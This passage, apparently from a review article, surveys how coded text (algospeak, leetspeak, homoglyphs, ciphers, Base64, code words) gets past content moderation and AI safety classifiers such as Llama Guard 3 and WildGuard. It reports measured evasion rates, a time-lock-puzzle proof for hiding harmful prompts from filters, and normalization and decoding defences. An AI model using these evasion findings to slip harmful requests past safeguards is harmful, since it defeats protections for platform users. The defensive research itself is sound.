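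share who understand ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + e^(a × (d − b)))

Here d is the amount of coding, a is how steeply understanding falls as d rises, and b is the "majority-understandable threshold", the amount of coding at which half the readers no longer understand the text. Beyond that threshold, algospeak becomes a private code. The threshold depends on the audience, since people who share slang and references can follow heavier coding. Writers who want to reach many people have a reason to stay below it.

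To test the idea, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words containing common COVID-19 misinformation. GPT-4o classified them all as misinformation and picked the six words in each that most influenced its classification. A researcher then coded those words, starting with the most influential, to make five versions of each sentence with about 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text changed. Repeating this with seven coding strategies produced 700 coded sentences (20 × 5 × 7).

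Seven language models each did two tasks. In the first, they decided whether a sentence contained misinformation. In the second, they tried to restore the original words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of results to find where a model's success fell to half. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, in coded words per sentence:

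| Strategy | Half the sentences pass as harmless | Half the recovery attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling that gives a non-word | Not reached | Not reached |
| Respelling based on sound | About 5 | Not reached |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Respelling that gives another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |

The study's appendix gives 3.7 instead of 2.7 for code words. The lower figure fits better with the study's finding that 80% of sentences passed once they contained four code words.

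GPT-4o-mini still caught more than 80% of the sentences with altered spellings at the highest level of coding, and it could usually restore the original words. Substitutions such as "3" for "e" are so common online that they have little effect on a general-purpose language model, although a word list misses them completely.

Code words had a very different effect. With one code word in a sentence, GPT-4o-mini restored the original word only 40% of the time, but the fitted curve implies that it still flagged over 90% of those sentences, evidently because the rest of the sentence revealed the topic. Detection fell only when code words replaced several of the most telling words. The detection and restoration columns aren't directly comparable, though, because detection is counted over whole sentences, most of whose words are still plain, and restoration over individual words.

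More capable models weren't better at catching code words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast let half the sentences through when they contained about 1.7 code words, and GPT-4o did so at 2.0. These three models were also the best at recovering the original words. This may be because they more literally followed the prompt's instruction to judge only the given sentence. A sentence about masks may not be misinformation as written once a code word replaces "masks". With 20 sentences, the differences between models could also be due to chance.

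The study has other limits. It covers one topic in English, one researcher wrote the coded versions, and each curve has only six points. No people took part in the recovery task, so we still don't know at what point human readers lose the meaning. None of the seven models is newer than late 2025, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. I expect the contrast between spelling and code words to hold longer than the specific numbers, because a newer model may well be better at reading unfamiliar spellings but still can't know a code word invented after its training.

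### Classifiers that read the text but let it through

A classifier might also decode a coded message and still label it safe. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, looked for this failure inside two open-weight classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The distinction matters because more training on correct verdicts could help a classifier that already represents the harmful content, but it won't do much for one that can't decode the text.

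The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that takes another model's internal activity as input. They trained it to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text, then applied it unchanged to coded versions of the requests. If the probe still flagged a harmful request that Llama Guard 3 let through, that would suggest Llama Guard 3's internal activity contained the information needed to catch the request, but its classification didn't use it.

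Llama Guard 3 blocked none of 100 harmful requests written in one shift cipher. A probe of the classifier suggested that it had understood 77 of them, but the probe had apparently picked up surface features, since the language model that Llama Guard 3 is built on can't decode that cipher at all. Length is one feature that can mislead such a probe, because the harmful and harmless requests differed in length and coding preserved the difference.

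Stricter controls removed most of the apparent findings. The probe could be trusted on only 3 of 19 encodings for Llama Guard 3, down from 17, and on 4 for WildGuard, down from 12. The clearest remaining case was text with invisible characters between the letters, where Llama Guard 3 represented the harmful content but passed the request in about 8 of 100 cases, and WildGuard did the same in about 7. The researchers regard these figures as minimums. They also warn that the probe shows only that the information was present, since they didn't test whether the classifiers could have used it.

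When harmful requests were written in true ciphers, neither classifier blocked more than 2 of 100. The probe couldn't establish whether the classifiers had decoded any of them. They probably didn't decode most of them, but this is inferred from how poorly the underlying models decode ciphers.

The researchers also found little sign that either classifier blocks text merely because it looks coded, so an operator can't count on strange formatting to trigger a block.

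### Error rates by encoding and by system

Two classifiers can respond very differently to the same encoding. Unicode, the standard that gives each character its code, includes wide versions of Latin letters for use alongside Chinese and Japanese. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues wrote 100 harmful requests in these letters, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none. WildGuard isn't lenient in general, since it blocked 45 of 100 harmless requests on similar topics when they were in plain text.

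In October 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues compared newer systems in *Same Attack, Different Judge*. They tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI product that answers preset questions with probabilities instead of generating text, against five general-purpose language models acting as judges: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM. They also ran some tests on purpose-built classifiers, including Llama Guard 3. The researchers work at Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory, and their paper mentions no tie to TypeSafe AI.

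The researchers took the harmful requests that each system had flagged in plain text and counted how many it let through once they were coded or translated into Chinese. Jev let through 9% in leetspeak, 10% in Base64 and none with homoglyphs, while every other system let through some with homoglyphs. All six systems let through between 8% and 14% of the Chinese translations, with no reliable difference between them. The Base64 requests came with an instruction to decode them, which may itself have made the systems more likely to flag them.

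Some of these misses come from inconsistent verdicts rather than from coding. When the researchers sent the same plain request again, the general-purpose models changed their verdicts 5% to 9% of the time, compared with 1% for Jev. A 10% miss rate is therefore stronger evidence that coding caused the misses for Jev than for GPT-6 Astra. Jev's caution also led it to flag 27% of harmless requests, while the others flagged between 9% and 17%.

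Such comparisons easily go wrong. In an early version of the translation test, the model that translated the requests silently refused 43% of them. Jev then appeared to miss 8% and the general-purpose models 23% to 38%, but this gap disappeared once every request had been translated.

The researchers tested Llama Guard 3 on only one kind of coded text, phishing emails with homoglyphs, and didn't run the purpose-built classifiers on the coded harmful requests. The study therefore gives little evidence about how such classifiers compare with general-purpose models across encodings. It does show that a classifier built for safety isn't necessarily hard to fool. When each uncoded phishing email included one plain sentence about its purpose, Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of those it had caught without the sentence. The same sentence had no effect on Jev.

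Li and colleagues used the same 100 harmful requests as Zhang, Feng and colleagues, but the two groups presented them differently and tested different sets of encodings. Even so, the contrast is large. The two small classifiers blocked almost none of the requests in any true cipher, while Jev 

flagged about nine in ten of the requests it had caught in plain text when they were encoded in Base64. Low recall on ciphers is therefore a weakness of particular classifiers that other services can avoid.

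### Coded text on Weibo and Roblox

Laboratory tests of codes don't measure how often people use them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, studied 620,045 posts on Weibo and Reddit about video games, focusing on romance games played mainly by women. They used language models to find toxic posts and the words that made them toxic. In the romance-game communities, 39.89% of the distinct toxic expressions on Weibo were disguised, compared with 22.77% on Reddit.

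About two-thirds of the disguised expressions on Weibo were slang and memes that only insiders would understand. People also use slang to show they belong to a group, so many of these writers may not have been trying to avoid moderation. Letter abbreviations made up 6.58% of all distinct toxic expressions, replaced characters 5.03% and emoji 1.79%. Changing individual characters was a small part of the total, as it was in the TikTok and Bluesky posts that Firoozfar and colleagues analysed.

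Toxic Weibo posts with disguised expressions received 26.8 comments on average, compared with 8.4 for those without. The researchers suggest that Weibo makes openly toxic posts less visible but misses disguised ones. That is plausible, but insider slang is also common in quarrels between fan groups, which would attract many comments anyway.

General-purpose toxicity detectors missed many of the toxic posts. On Weibo, Google's Perspective API caught 58% of the posts the researchers had labeled toxic, the Chinese classifier COLD caught 20%, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 12%. DeepSeek-V3, prompted with a definition and five examples, caught 80%. Coded language probably explains only some of the misses. GPT-4o, given a similar prompt, caught 40% on Weibo but only 10% on Reddit, where people are more direct, so it seems to have used a narrower definition of toxicity than the researchers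 did.

On Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, an automatic filter masks parts of chat messages before other players see them. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues recorded about 2 million messages from 105,214 users in four games. The filter had masked something in 88,273 of the messages (4.3%).

The researchers grouped the messages into about 39,000 conversations of 50 lines and used a language model to look for harmful content that was still visible. It labelled 5,208 conversations as definitely unsafe. People reviewed 440 of these and confirmed 322 (73%). The researchers call their results a lower bound because the model found only 71% of the unsafe conversations in a labelled test. But only 31% of the conversations it flagged in that test were unsafe, so the number it flagged is a poor estimate of the true total.

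To study evasion, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users who had already had messages masked by the filter. Many of these users responded by changing their wording or spelling, including with leetspeak and code words, and kept adjusting until something got through. Often the meaning was clear only when several messages were read together, so a filter that judges each message separately will miss it even if it can interpret the code. The researchers don't report a success rate for any type of evasion, and they couldn't measure the filter's recall because they had no access to the messages before filtering.

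### What no filter can guarantee

Two theoretical papers ask whether a good enough filter could catch every coded message. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a filter on a model's answers can't, if the user may have agreed on a code with the model. Their argument has three premises:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The filter doesn't know which code, if any, the user has in mind.
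- A coded version of a forbidden text is just as forbidden as the original, provided that the user can decode it.

Under these premises, any harmless-looking answer might be the coded form of a forbidden one. "The sourdough is ready when a spoonful of it floats in water" could stand for anything two parties had agreed on. The filter must therefore block every answer or none. The proof holds regardless of computing power.

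The researchers acknowledge that real models may fail to apply complicated codes correctly. The second premise also assumes more than it seems to, because a user who explains a code in the prompt also reveals it to any filter that checks the prompt. The researchers respond with a separate argument based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can determine what every possible program will do. A prompt that contains a program for encoding the answer might therefore get past the prompt filter too. But they note that the theorem is about idealized computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. They conclude that services should also rely on ordinary security measures, such as controlling access and monitoring users.

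Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask what happens when a filter has much less computing power than the model it guards. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but takes a set amount of work to solve. In the classic version, the solver starts with a number r, squares it t times in a row, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by n at each step. Here is a tiny example with r = 2, t = 5 and n = 35:

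2 → 4 → 16 → 11 → 16 → 11

Nobody knows how to skip steps without knowing the prime factors of n. The puzzle's creator knows that 35 = 5 × 7. Squaring five times raises 2 to the power 32, but the creator can replace 32 with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24, which is 8. The creator then only needs to compute 2⁸ = 256 and divide by 35, which leaves the answer, 11, as the remainder. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and t can be enormous, so solving the puzzle takes far longer than creating it.

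The proof combines such a puzzle with an ordinary-looking prompt:

1. The sender encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A program that writes harmless prompts normally makes random choices between possible words. The sender uses these bits to make the choices instead, so the result looks like any other harmless prompt.
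3. The model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request.
4. The filter can't afford to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model and some way of writing harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model works. Further theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, but they require the model to share a secret key with the user or publish a key of its own. Another theorem extends the result to filters that check the model's answers, when the harm is hidden in a puzzle that the filter can't solve in time.

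These proofs assume that time-lock puzzles, one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) or public-key encryption exist. None of these assumptions has been proved or refuted. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove that P and NP are different, an open problem. A large quantum computer would break the squaring puzzle, but Ball and colleagues point to newer time-lock puzzles based on a problem that may resist quantum computers.

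The theorems assume that the filter is much weaker than the chatbot, but this is partly the operator's choice, since a service could use an equally powerful classifier. Ball and colleagues reply that the operator would then have to make sure the classifier itself could be trusted, and might as well use it in place of the chatbot. Other researchers try to avoid the theorems by not relying on an outside filter. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), for example, proposes combining the probabilities that several models give to an answer instead of inspecting the answer.

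Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof may be contrived, since it looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds. But they argue that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts. Zhang, Feng and colleagues cite some practical evidence from Fairoze and others (2026), who built prompts that a chatbot could decipher but a weaker filter couldn't. The prompts defeated four commercial systems and 14 open-weight classifiers.

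These theorems cover the worst case, and ordinary algospeak is far from it. They show that some harmful messages can always get through, but a filter could still catch 99% of the messages people actually send. The hidden prompts in the main proof work only because decoding them takes more computation than the filter has available. Algospeak has to be easy to decode, because its writers want thousands of strangers to understand it at a glance. More computing power won't help a filter catch "cute winter boots" unless the filter also learns what the phrase means to many TikTok users.

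## Turning text back into standard form before classification

A classifier that misses "pr0t3st" may well catch it if a program first changes the spelling back to "protest". This normalization needs no retraining, can run in front of any classifier, and in its simplest forms takes almost no computation. However, the program has to infer what the writer meant, and it is sometimes wrong.

### One sentence through eight steps

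*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes most of the steps below, and *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest. In the example, the plain text is "The protest will start soon, at 7pm in hall 12. Map: example.org/m4p". In the coded version, the "e" in "The" is Cyrillic, "start" is in wide letters, and the dot in "s·oooon" stands for an invisible character.

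| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Coded text | Thе p r o t e s t w1ll ｓｔａｒｔ s·oooon, at 7pm in ha11 12. Map: example.org/m4p |
| 1. Protect web addresses and numbers | Thе p r o t e s t w1ll ｓｔａｒｔ s·oooon, at 7pm in ha11 ‹number›. Map: ‹link› |
| 2. Apply Unicode normalization | Thе p r o t e s t w1ll start s·oooon, at 7pm in ha11 ‹number›. Map: ‹link› |
| 3. Replace homoglyphs | The p r o t e s t w1ll start s·oooon, at 7pm in ha11 ‹number›. Map: ‹link› |
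| 4. Remove invisible characters | The p r o t e s t w1ll start soooon, at 7pm in ha11 ‹number›. Map: ‹link› |
| 5. Repair spacing | The protest w1ll start soooon, at 7pm in ha11 ‹number›. Map: ‹link› |
| 6. Shorten repeated letters | The protest w1ll start soon, at 7pm in ha11 ‹number›. Map: ‹link› |
| 7. Reverse leetspeak | The protest will start soon, at tpm in haii ‹number›. Map: ‹link› |
| 8. Restore the protected parts and classify | The protest will start soon, at tpm in haii 12. Map: example.org/m4p |

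Step 7 always replaces "1" with "i", which correctly turns "w1ll" into "will" but turns "ha11" into "haii". Using "l" instead would produce "hall" but also "wlll". A program could try both letters for every "1" and look for real words, but ten such digits would give 1,024 combinations.

The other mistake is "tpm". Step 1 protects only numbers that stand alone, so the program changed the real 7 in "7pm" to a letter, and it would change "MP3" to "MPE". If it protected every word containing a digit, it would leave all leetspeak unchanged. Step 1 already leaves some unchanged, such as "1337", the leetspeak spelling of "leet", because it looks like an ordinary number.

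The earlier steps can fail too. Step 5 joins any run of single letters, so "a p r o t e s t" would become "aprotest". Step 6 cuts three or more repeats of a letter to two, which turns "staaart" into "staart". Cutting them to one would give "start", but it would also turn "soooon" into "son". Step 7 changes "s0000n" to "soooon", which isn't shortened because step 6 has already run.

Steps 2 and 3 are separate because Unicode lists wide letters as variants of ordinary ones, but treats the Cyrillic "е" as a separate letter. Replacing it takes a table of look-alikes, often called confusables. That table can damage real Russian, where "сор" means litter but would come out as the English word "cop". Mady and colleagues' program also strips accents, which does little harm in English but would turn the Polish word for court, "sąd", into the word for orchard, "sad". Removing every invisible character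 can also damage text in other languages, such as Persian, which uses one of them in its spelling. An operator therefore needs different rules for different languages.

### Results for a Polish classifier

Baszta, a small classifier (124 million parameters) from the Polish software company Billennium, checks text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Górski and colleagues altered 520 harmful Polish prompts in six ways and ran the classifier with and without normalization. They measured macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the five categories) and the share of decisions that changed when the text was altered. On unaltered text, macro F1 was 0.496.

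| Alteration | Macro F1, as written | Macro F1, normalized | Decisions changed, as written | Decisions changed, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |

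Normalization completely undid the homoglyphs, because each look-alike has only one sensible replacement. It recovered about 69% of the F1 lost to leetspeak, and 54% of the loss when several alterations were combined. The program deliberately doesn't restore missing accents, because it would have to guess which letters had them.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Górski and colleagues point out that their program reverses changes they had made themselves, and that the classifier had been trained on three of the six kinds of alteration. They therefore claim success only against codes they can generate, not against people who adapt to the filter. Macro F1 is also a noisy measure here, because very few of the prompts are vulgar.

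The test also contains no harmless prompts, so it can't show how many harmless messages normalization would cause the classifier to flag. Baszta already flagged 85.5% of acceptable posts at the same settings in a benchmark based on moderators' decisions.

### Normalizing in use but not in training

It might seem natural to normalize a classifier's training data in the same way as the text it will later judge. Mady and colleagues tested this on a detector of AI-generated text. Their test set, RAID, includes texts that its creators altered to fool such detectors. The figures below are the share of AI-written texts caught when the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones:

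| Training data | Original text in use | Normalized text in use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Normalized | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Normalizing the training data removed useful examples. RAID contains several altered copies of each article, and when the alteration is a homoglyph, an invisible character or extra white space, normalization restores the original exactly. Duplicate removal then deletes these copies because they are identical. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 1,223 were still distinct after normalization, a loss of 35.4%.

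Without normalization, a detector trained on the remaining data, which contained none of these alterations, caught 11% of AI-written texts with homoglyphs and 1% of those with invisible characters. A detector trained on the original data caught 86% and 74%, respectively. Normalizing its input raised both figures to 97%, the same as for unaltered text.

There is strong evidence against training a detector on normalized text only when the detector will then judge text as written. When text was normalized before classification, training on the original data gained just 2 points, a small difference given that three training runs of one version of the detector varied by up to 10.7 points on this measure. The normalized training set was also smaller, which could explain part of the gain. Still, training on original text is the safer choice, because the normalizer will sometimes miss a disguise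 and pass it to the classifier unchanged.

Normalization made almost no difference on two English test collections without obfuscated text, so it seems to do little harm to ordinary English. But the program tested doesn't reverse leetspeak or join separated letters, the steps most likely to damage harmless text.

A coded spelling can itself be useful evidence. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia et al., 2026) describes a system for classifying chat from the game World of Tanks. Part of the system treats a word as a sign of a harmful category if at least five training messages contain it and at least 80% of them belong to that category. It learned some leetspeak spellings this way, without converting them to standard form. Another part lowercases messages, strips punctuation, shortens repeated letters and looks for an exact match among labelled messages. This raised macro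 F1 only from 0.603 to 0.611, but it applied only to the roughly 6% of messages on which two classifiers disagreed. An operator could use both kinds of evidence by classifying the original and the normalized text and taking the higher score, though this may produce more false positives.

### Restoring Chinese by sound

Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so writers can replace a sensitive word with an innocent one that sounds like it. Pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, makes the similarity visible. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real posts, half of them offensive, that used such replacements on the social network RedNote. They asked language models to judge each post, first alone and then with a pinyin version without tones.

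Adding pinyin raised GPT-4o's recall from 43.6% to 50.0%, while its false positives rose from 6 to 9 out of 250. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered recall to 37.2%. In one example, the text literally means that a building is sheltered from the wind, but it sounds like an insult. GPT-4o analyzed the literal meaning and found nothing wrong. Adding pinyin takes little extra computation, since a simple program can produce it and the model only has to read a longer prompt.

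*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that restores the original words in disguised Chinese text. The program links characters that have the same pinyin, ignoring tones, and sounds that regional accents confuse, such as "n" and "l". It then looks for strings that could be soundalikes of words on a list of toxic terms. On one dataset, it correctly restored 78% of the disguised characters, but only about 10% of its changes were right. For instance, it wrongly matched the word for "clean" (*gān jìng*) with a word for an internet troll (*gàng jīng*).

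To remove the false matches, the researchers compared two probabilities from a language model:

score = log P(original sentence) − log P(sentence with the replacement)

A negative score means the replacement makes the sentence more natural, so the program accepts it. It takes the strongest candidate first, then recalculates the rest, because each correction changes the context. This check raised precision to 90% but lowered recall to 64%. On another dataset, precision was already 86% without the check, so the benefit depends a good deal on the text.

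The same check could choose between "haii" and "hall" in the English example. It takes much more compute than a substitution table, because a 7-billion-parameter language model has to score every candidate, but less than having that model write out a corrected sentence. A smaller model used even less compute, with 83% precision and 55% recall.

Normalization that relies on a word list can restore only the words on that list. Wang and colleagues found that models failed at three stages with altered Chinese characters: reading them, recovering the message and judging it. Normalization can't fix failures at the last stage, where the model understands the message but misjudges it.

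### Finding and decoding ciphers

A program can also reverse the most common ciphers with fixed rules. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a decoder in front of Llama Guard 3. The decoder first tries Base64, then checks for Zulu and translates it into English. If neither applies, it tries every shift of the alphabet and keeps the result that a language detector rates most like English. For example, a shift of 13 turns "Gur cebgrfg fgnegf ng abba" into "The protest starts at noon".

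Decoding rules need safeguards because ordinary words can look encoded. "Noon" is valid Base64, so the decoder must reject results that aren't readable text. A short coded text can also decode to more than one sensible word. Moving each letter of "cheer" forward seven places gives "jolly", so a program that tries every shift on a coded form of either word will find both.

Yang and colleagues tested ten ways of disguising harmful prompts, three of which the decoder covers. Llama Guard 3 alone blocked 57.7% of the prompts, and adding the decoder raised this to 76.2%. Further training on examples of the disguises, without the decoder, raised it to 92.3%, and combining the two raised it to 94.1%. The training examples used the same ten disguises as the test, so these figures may overstate how well training would work on new disguises. The complete system blocked 98.7% of the Base64 prompts, compared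 with 2.6% for Llama Guard 3 alone, and 84.9% of the shift-cipher prompts, compared with 4.8%.

Wrongful flags rose from 0.13% to 1.12% of harmless prompts, but these prompts were all in plain English. The study left harmless encoded text, other languages and the decoder's running time for future work.

A cheaper method looks for signs of coding without trying to decode anything. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use the fragments that tokenizers produce from unusual text:

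characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 GPT-4o tokens in plain English, or 4.8 characters per token, and 294 tokens in a shift cipher, or 2.1. The test covered about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, including Base64 and heavy leetspeak. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, the best threshold, 2.92 characters per token, separated plain from coded prompts with 99.8% accuracy. Other tokenizers needed slightly different thresholds and did about as well.

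The check adds almost no computation, because a language model has to tokenize its input anyway. But a single coded word hardly changes the average of a long message. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking short stretches of about five tokens at a time. They give an example but don't measure false positives, which serial numbers, program code and rare names would probably cause.

The method also fails on Chinese and Arabic, whose ordinary text can have few characters per token. The researchers use a second tokenizer to identify and exclude text in such scripts, and they didn't test coded text in them. In any script, a low ratio of characters to tokens is only a reason to examine the text more closely.

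The most flexible option is to have a language model rewrite the message in plain language, since it can handle abbreviations and unusual misspellings that no lookup table contains. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* treats restoring coded neutral text as a separate task, so developers can test a decoder without using harmful text.

Simply asking a model to restore the text can work badly. GPT-4o scored 16 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 20 for restoring whole sentences correctly, on the dataset where Ma and colleagues' method scored 70. These models are old now, and newer ones may do much better. A decoder can also produce a fluent sentence that the writer never meant, as GPT-4 did with rare shift ciphers, and the classifier would then label that sentence instead of the intended one.

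Speed is the other problem. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production classifier with a target of answering 90% of calls within 100 milliseconds. Its median response time is about 25 milliseconds, largely because the model processes the message but generates almost no text. A decoder has to generate the whole message. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per token, a 60-token message would take 600 milliseconds. If the service decoded only the 1% of messages with unusually few characters per token, the average added delay would be 6 milliseconds, but the people who sent those messages would still wait more than half a second.

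### Why code words survive

"The music festival starts at noon" passes through all eight steps unchanged. Every letter is already in standard form, so the character rules have nothing to correct. Pinyin helps only if the code word sounds like the original. The number of characters per token is also normal.

A substitution dictionary works for a few code words. "Unalive" has hardly any other use, so replacing it with "dead" or "kill" is fairly safe. Replacing "music festival" with "protest" would cause the same false positives as putting the phrase on a word list. Comparing the probabilities of the original and substituted sentences doesn't solve this, because both are natural English.

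Character normalization misses much of the coded text on social media. In a study of gaming communities on Reddit, Zhang and colleagues found replaced characters in only 0.33% of the distinct toxic expressions, compared with 16.17% for insider slang and memes. Even a perfect character normalizer would have changed few of the expressions in that study.

### Filtering with a normalized copy

A developer who filters pretraining data can use normalization without changing what the model reads:

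1. Make a temporary copy of each document and normalize it.
2. Run the blocklist and the classifier on both the original and the copy.
3. If either version fails, remove the original from the corpus.
4. Otherwise, keep the original exactly as it was and delete the copy.

Training on the normalized copies would be a mistake. The rules would damage program code, product names and foreign words across the whole corpus, and the model would lose most of its exposure to the spellings its users will type.

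In a pipeline like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, the copy has to go through the blocklist too, or it may never reach the classifier. Suppose again that such a pipeline catches 93% of harmful documents in plain text and 6% of coded ones. If normalization fully restored half of the coded documents, recall on coded documents would rise to about 50%:

0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.06 ≈ 0.50

Converting text to standard form would change "s0urd0ugh" in a bread recipe back to "sourdough". It would not restore "sowerdoe" unless the developer added a step that matches words by sound, or a recipe in ROT13 unless the developer added a cipher decoder.

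Character rules need far less computation than a neural classifier, and the classifier has to read a second version only where normalization changed the text. Mistakes such as "haii" matter less here than in a running service because nobody sees the normalized copy. But a rule that turned part numbers into listed terms could remove many harmless technical pages. Wrongly removing even 0.2% of the 410 million documents in the *Deep Ignorance* corpus would mean losing 820,000 documents.

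No published study appears to have measured how much normalization would improve a pretraining filter. Zychlinski and Kainan recommend their method for cleaning training data but tested it only on prompts. Mady and colleagues normalized training data, but for a detector. A developer could measure the effect by testing a filter on encoded copies of documents it already catches, with and without normalization. The test would also need a large sample of ordinary pages to count new false positives.

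### Lawful speech in disguise

The main objection to normalization is that it also undoes coded language used by people with good reason to use it. A sex educator writes "seggs" because she expects a filter to misclassify her lesson as pornography. Survivors of abuse may avoid the words for what happened to them because they expect a similar error. If the filter does misclassify the plain wording, normalizing their text will cause the error they were trying to avoid.

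Suppose that a platform has 1,000 coded posts, 900 of them lawful and 100 harmful, and that normalization changes the flag rates as follows. All the numbers are invented:

| | Lawful posts flagged | Harmful posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 9 of 900 (1%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 69% |
| Normalized | 90 of 900 (10%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 50% |

With normalization, the platform catches 70 more harmful posts and wrongly flags 81 more lawful ones. The outcome depends mostly on how often the classifier wrongly flags lawful posts written in plain language. If that rate were only 1%, normalization would do lawful users almost no harm. Some might even benefit, since Wang and colleagues found that altered characters also led models to flag acceptable posts more often.

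The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, made a broader case against relying on automated moderation in two articles in July 2026. In the first, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) argue that platforms have made permanent the automated moderation they expanded as an emergency measure during the pandemic. They cite a 2025 declaration in which international human rights representatives warned that AI moderation can lead to over-removal and discrimination.

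In the second article, EFF cites leaked Meta documents showing that the company's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. EFF also notes that LGBTQ+ material is repeatedly misclassified as sexually explicit. Neither article discusses algospeak, but people use it partly because of errors like these.

EFF accepts automated moderation but wants it to help human moderators instead of replacing them. It wants companies to disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, and let users appeal, explain the context and get a prompt decision from a person. It also asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation. EFF endorses the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies should automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process. A decision that depends on software guessing the original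 spelling of a disguised word would often fall short of that standard.

The platforms' case rests largely on scale. R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* notes that services such as X and Snapchat moderate hundreds of millions of posts a year. Software can also remove disturbing material before a moderator has to look at it, a benefit that EFF accepts. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. That figure measures the software's share of the work, but not how much it missed or how many removals were wrong.

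Platforms can also argue that a filter anyone can defeat with a few digits is unfair because it penalizes only people who write plainly. Algospeak also protects educators poorly, as the complaints about "seggs" showed. Letting them use the ordinary words would serve them better, but a platform has to fix its classifier first.

A platform could reduce the harm by sending posts flagged after normalization to a reviewer instead of removing them automatically. The reviewer should see both the original post and the normalized version. Before using normalization, the platform could also test it on lawful coded posts about health, abuse and sexuality. Neither Górski and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran such a test, so it is unknown how often their methods would wrongly flag these posts.

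## Classifiers built for many languages

Developers can use a classifier that handles unfamiliar text as it stands, instead of normalizing the text to suit the classifier. They already build such classifiers because people write in many languages. "The protest starts at noon" and its Finnish translation, "Mielenosoitus alkaa keskipäivällä", share almost no tokens, yet a good multilingual classifier should give them similar scores. A classifier that recognizes a meaning in Finnish may also recognize it in leetspeak or ROT13.

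Classifiers built for many languages may struggle with coded text because language models are trained on far less ROT13 than Finnish. They might still work for two technical reasons. Language models represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways internally, whatever the language. Some classifiers also process text as single characters or bytes, so a changed letter doesn't turn a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

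### Shared representations of meaning

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers. In some of the layers, a sentence and its translation produce similar lists. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a classifier on these numbers. They chose the layer with the highest "U-Score":

U-Score = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

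The U-Score is the average similarity between translations minus the average similarity between unrelated sentences. If those averages were 0.8 and 0.3, the score would be 0.5. The researchers calculated it for Llama 3.3 70B, using 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers, including leetspeak, which they counted as a cipher. The score for natural languages peaked at layer 57 of 81. The score for ciphers was much lower, so the model mostly failed to connect enciphered sentences with their plain versions.

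The classifier is a very small network whose input is the average of layer 57's activations over all the tokens in a prompt. The researchers trained it on 2,800 prompts, half of them harmful, in 29 languages and 8 ciphers. They kept the other languages and ciphers, including leetspeak and Base64, for testing. No alphabet shift was larger than seven places, so they didn't test ROT13.

These are some of the results, as the percentage of prompts classified correctly:

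| Classifier | Well-resourced languages | Other languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88 | 86 | 73 |
| PolyGuard | 94 | 79 | 21 |
| AegisGuard (defensive version) | 88 | 76 | 83 |
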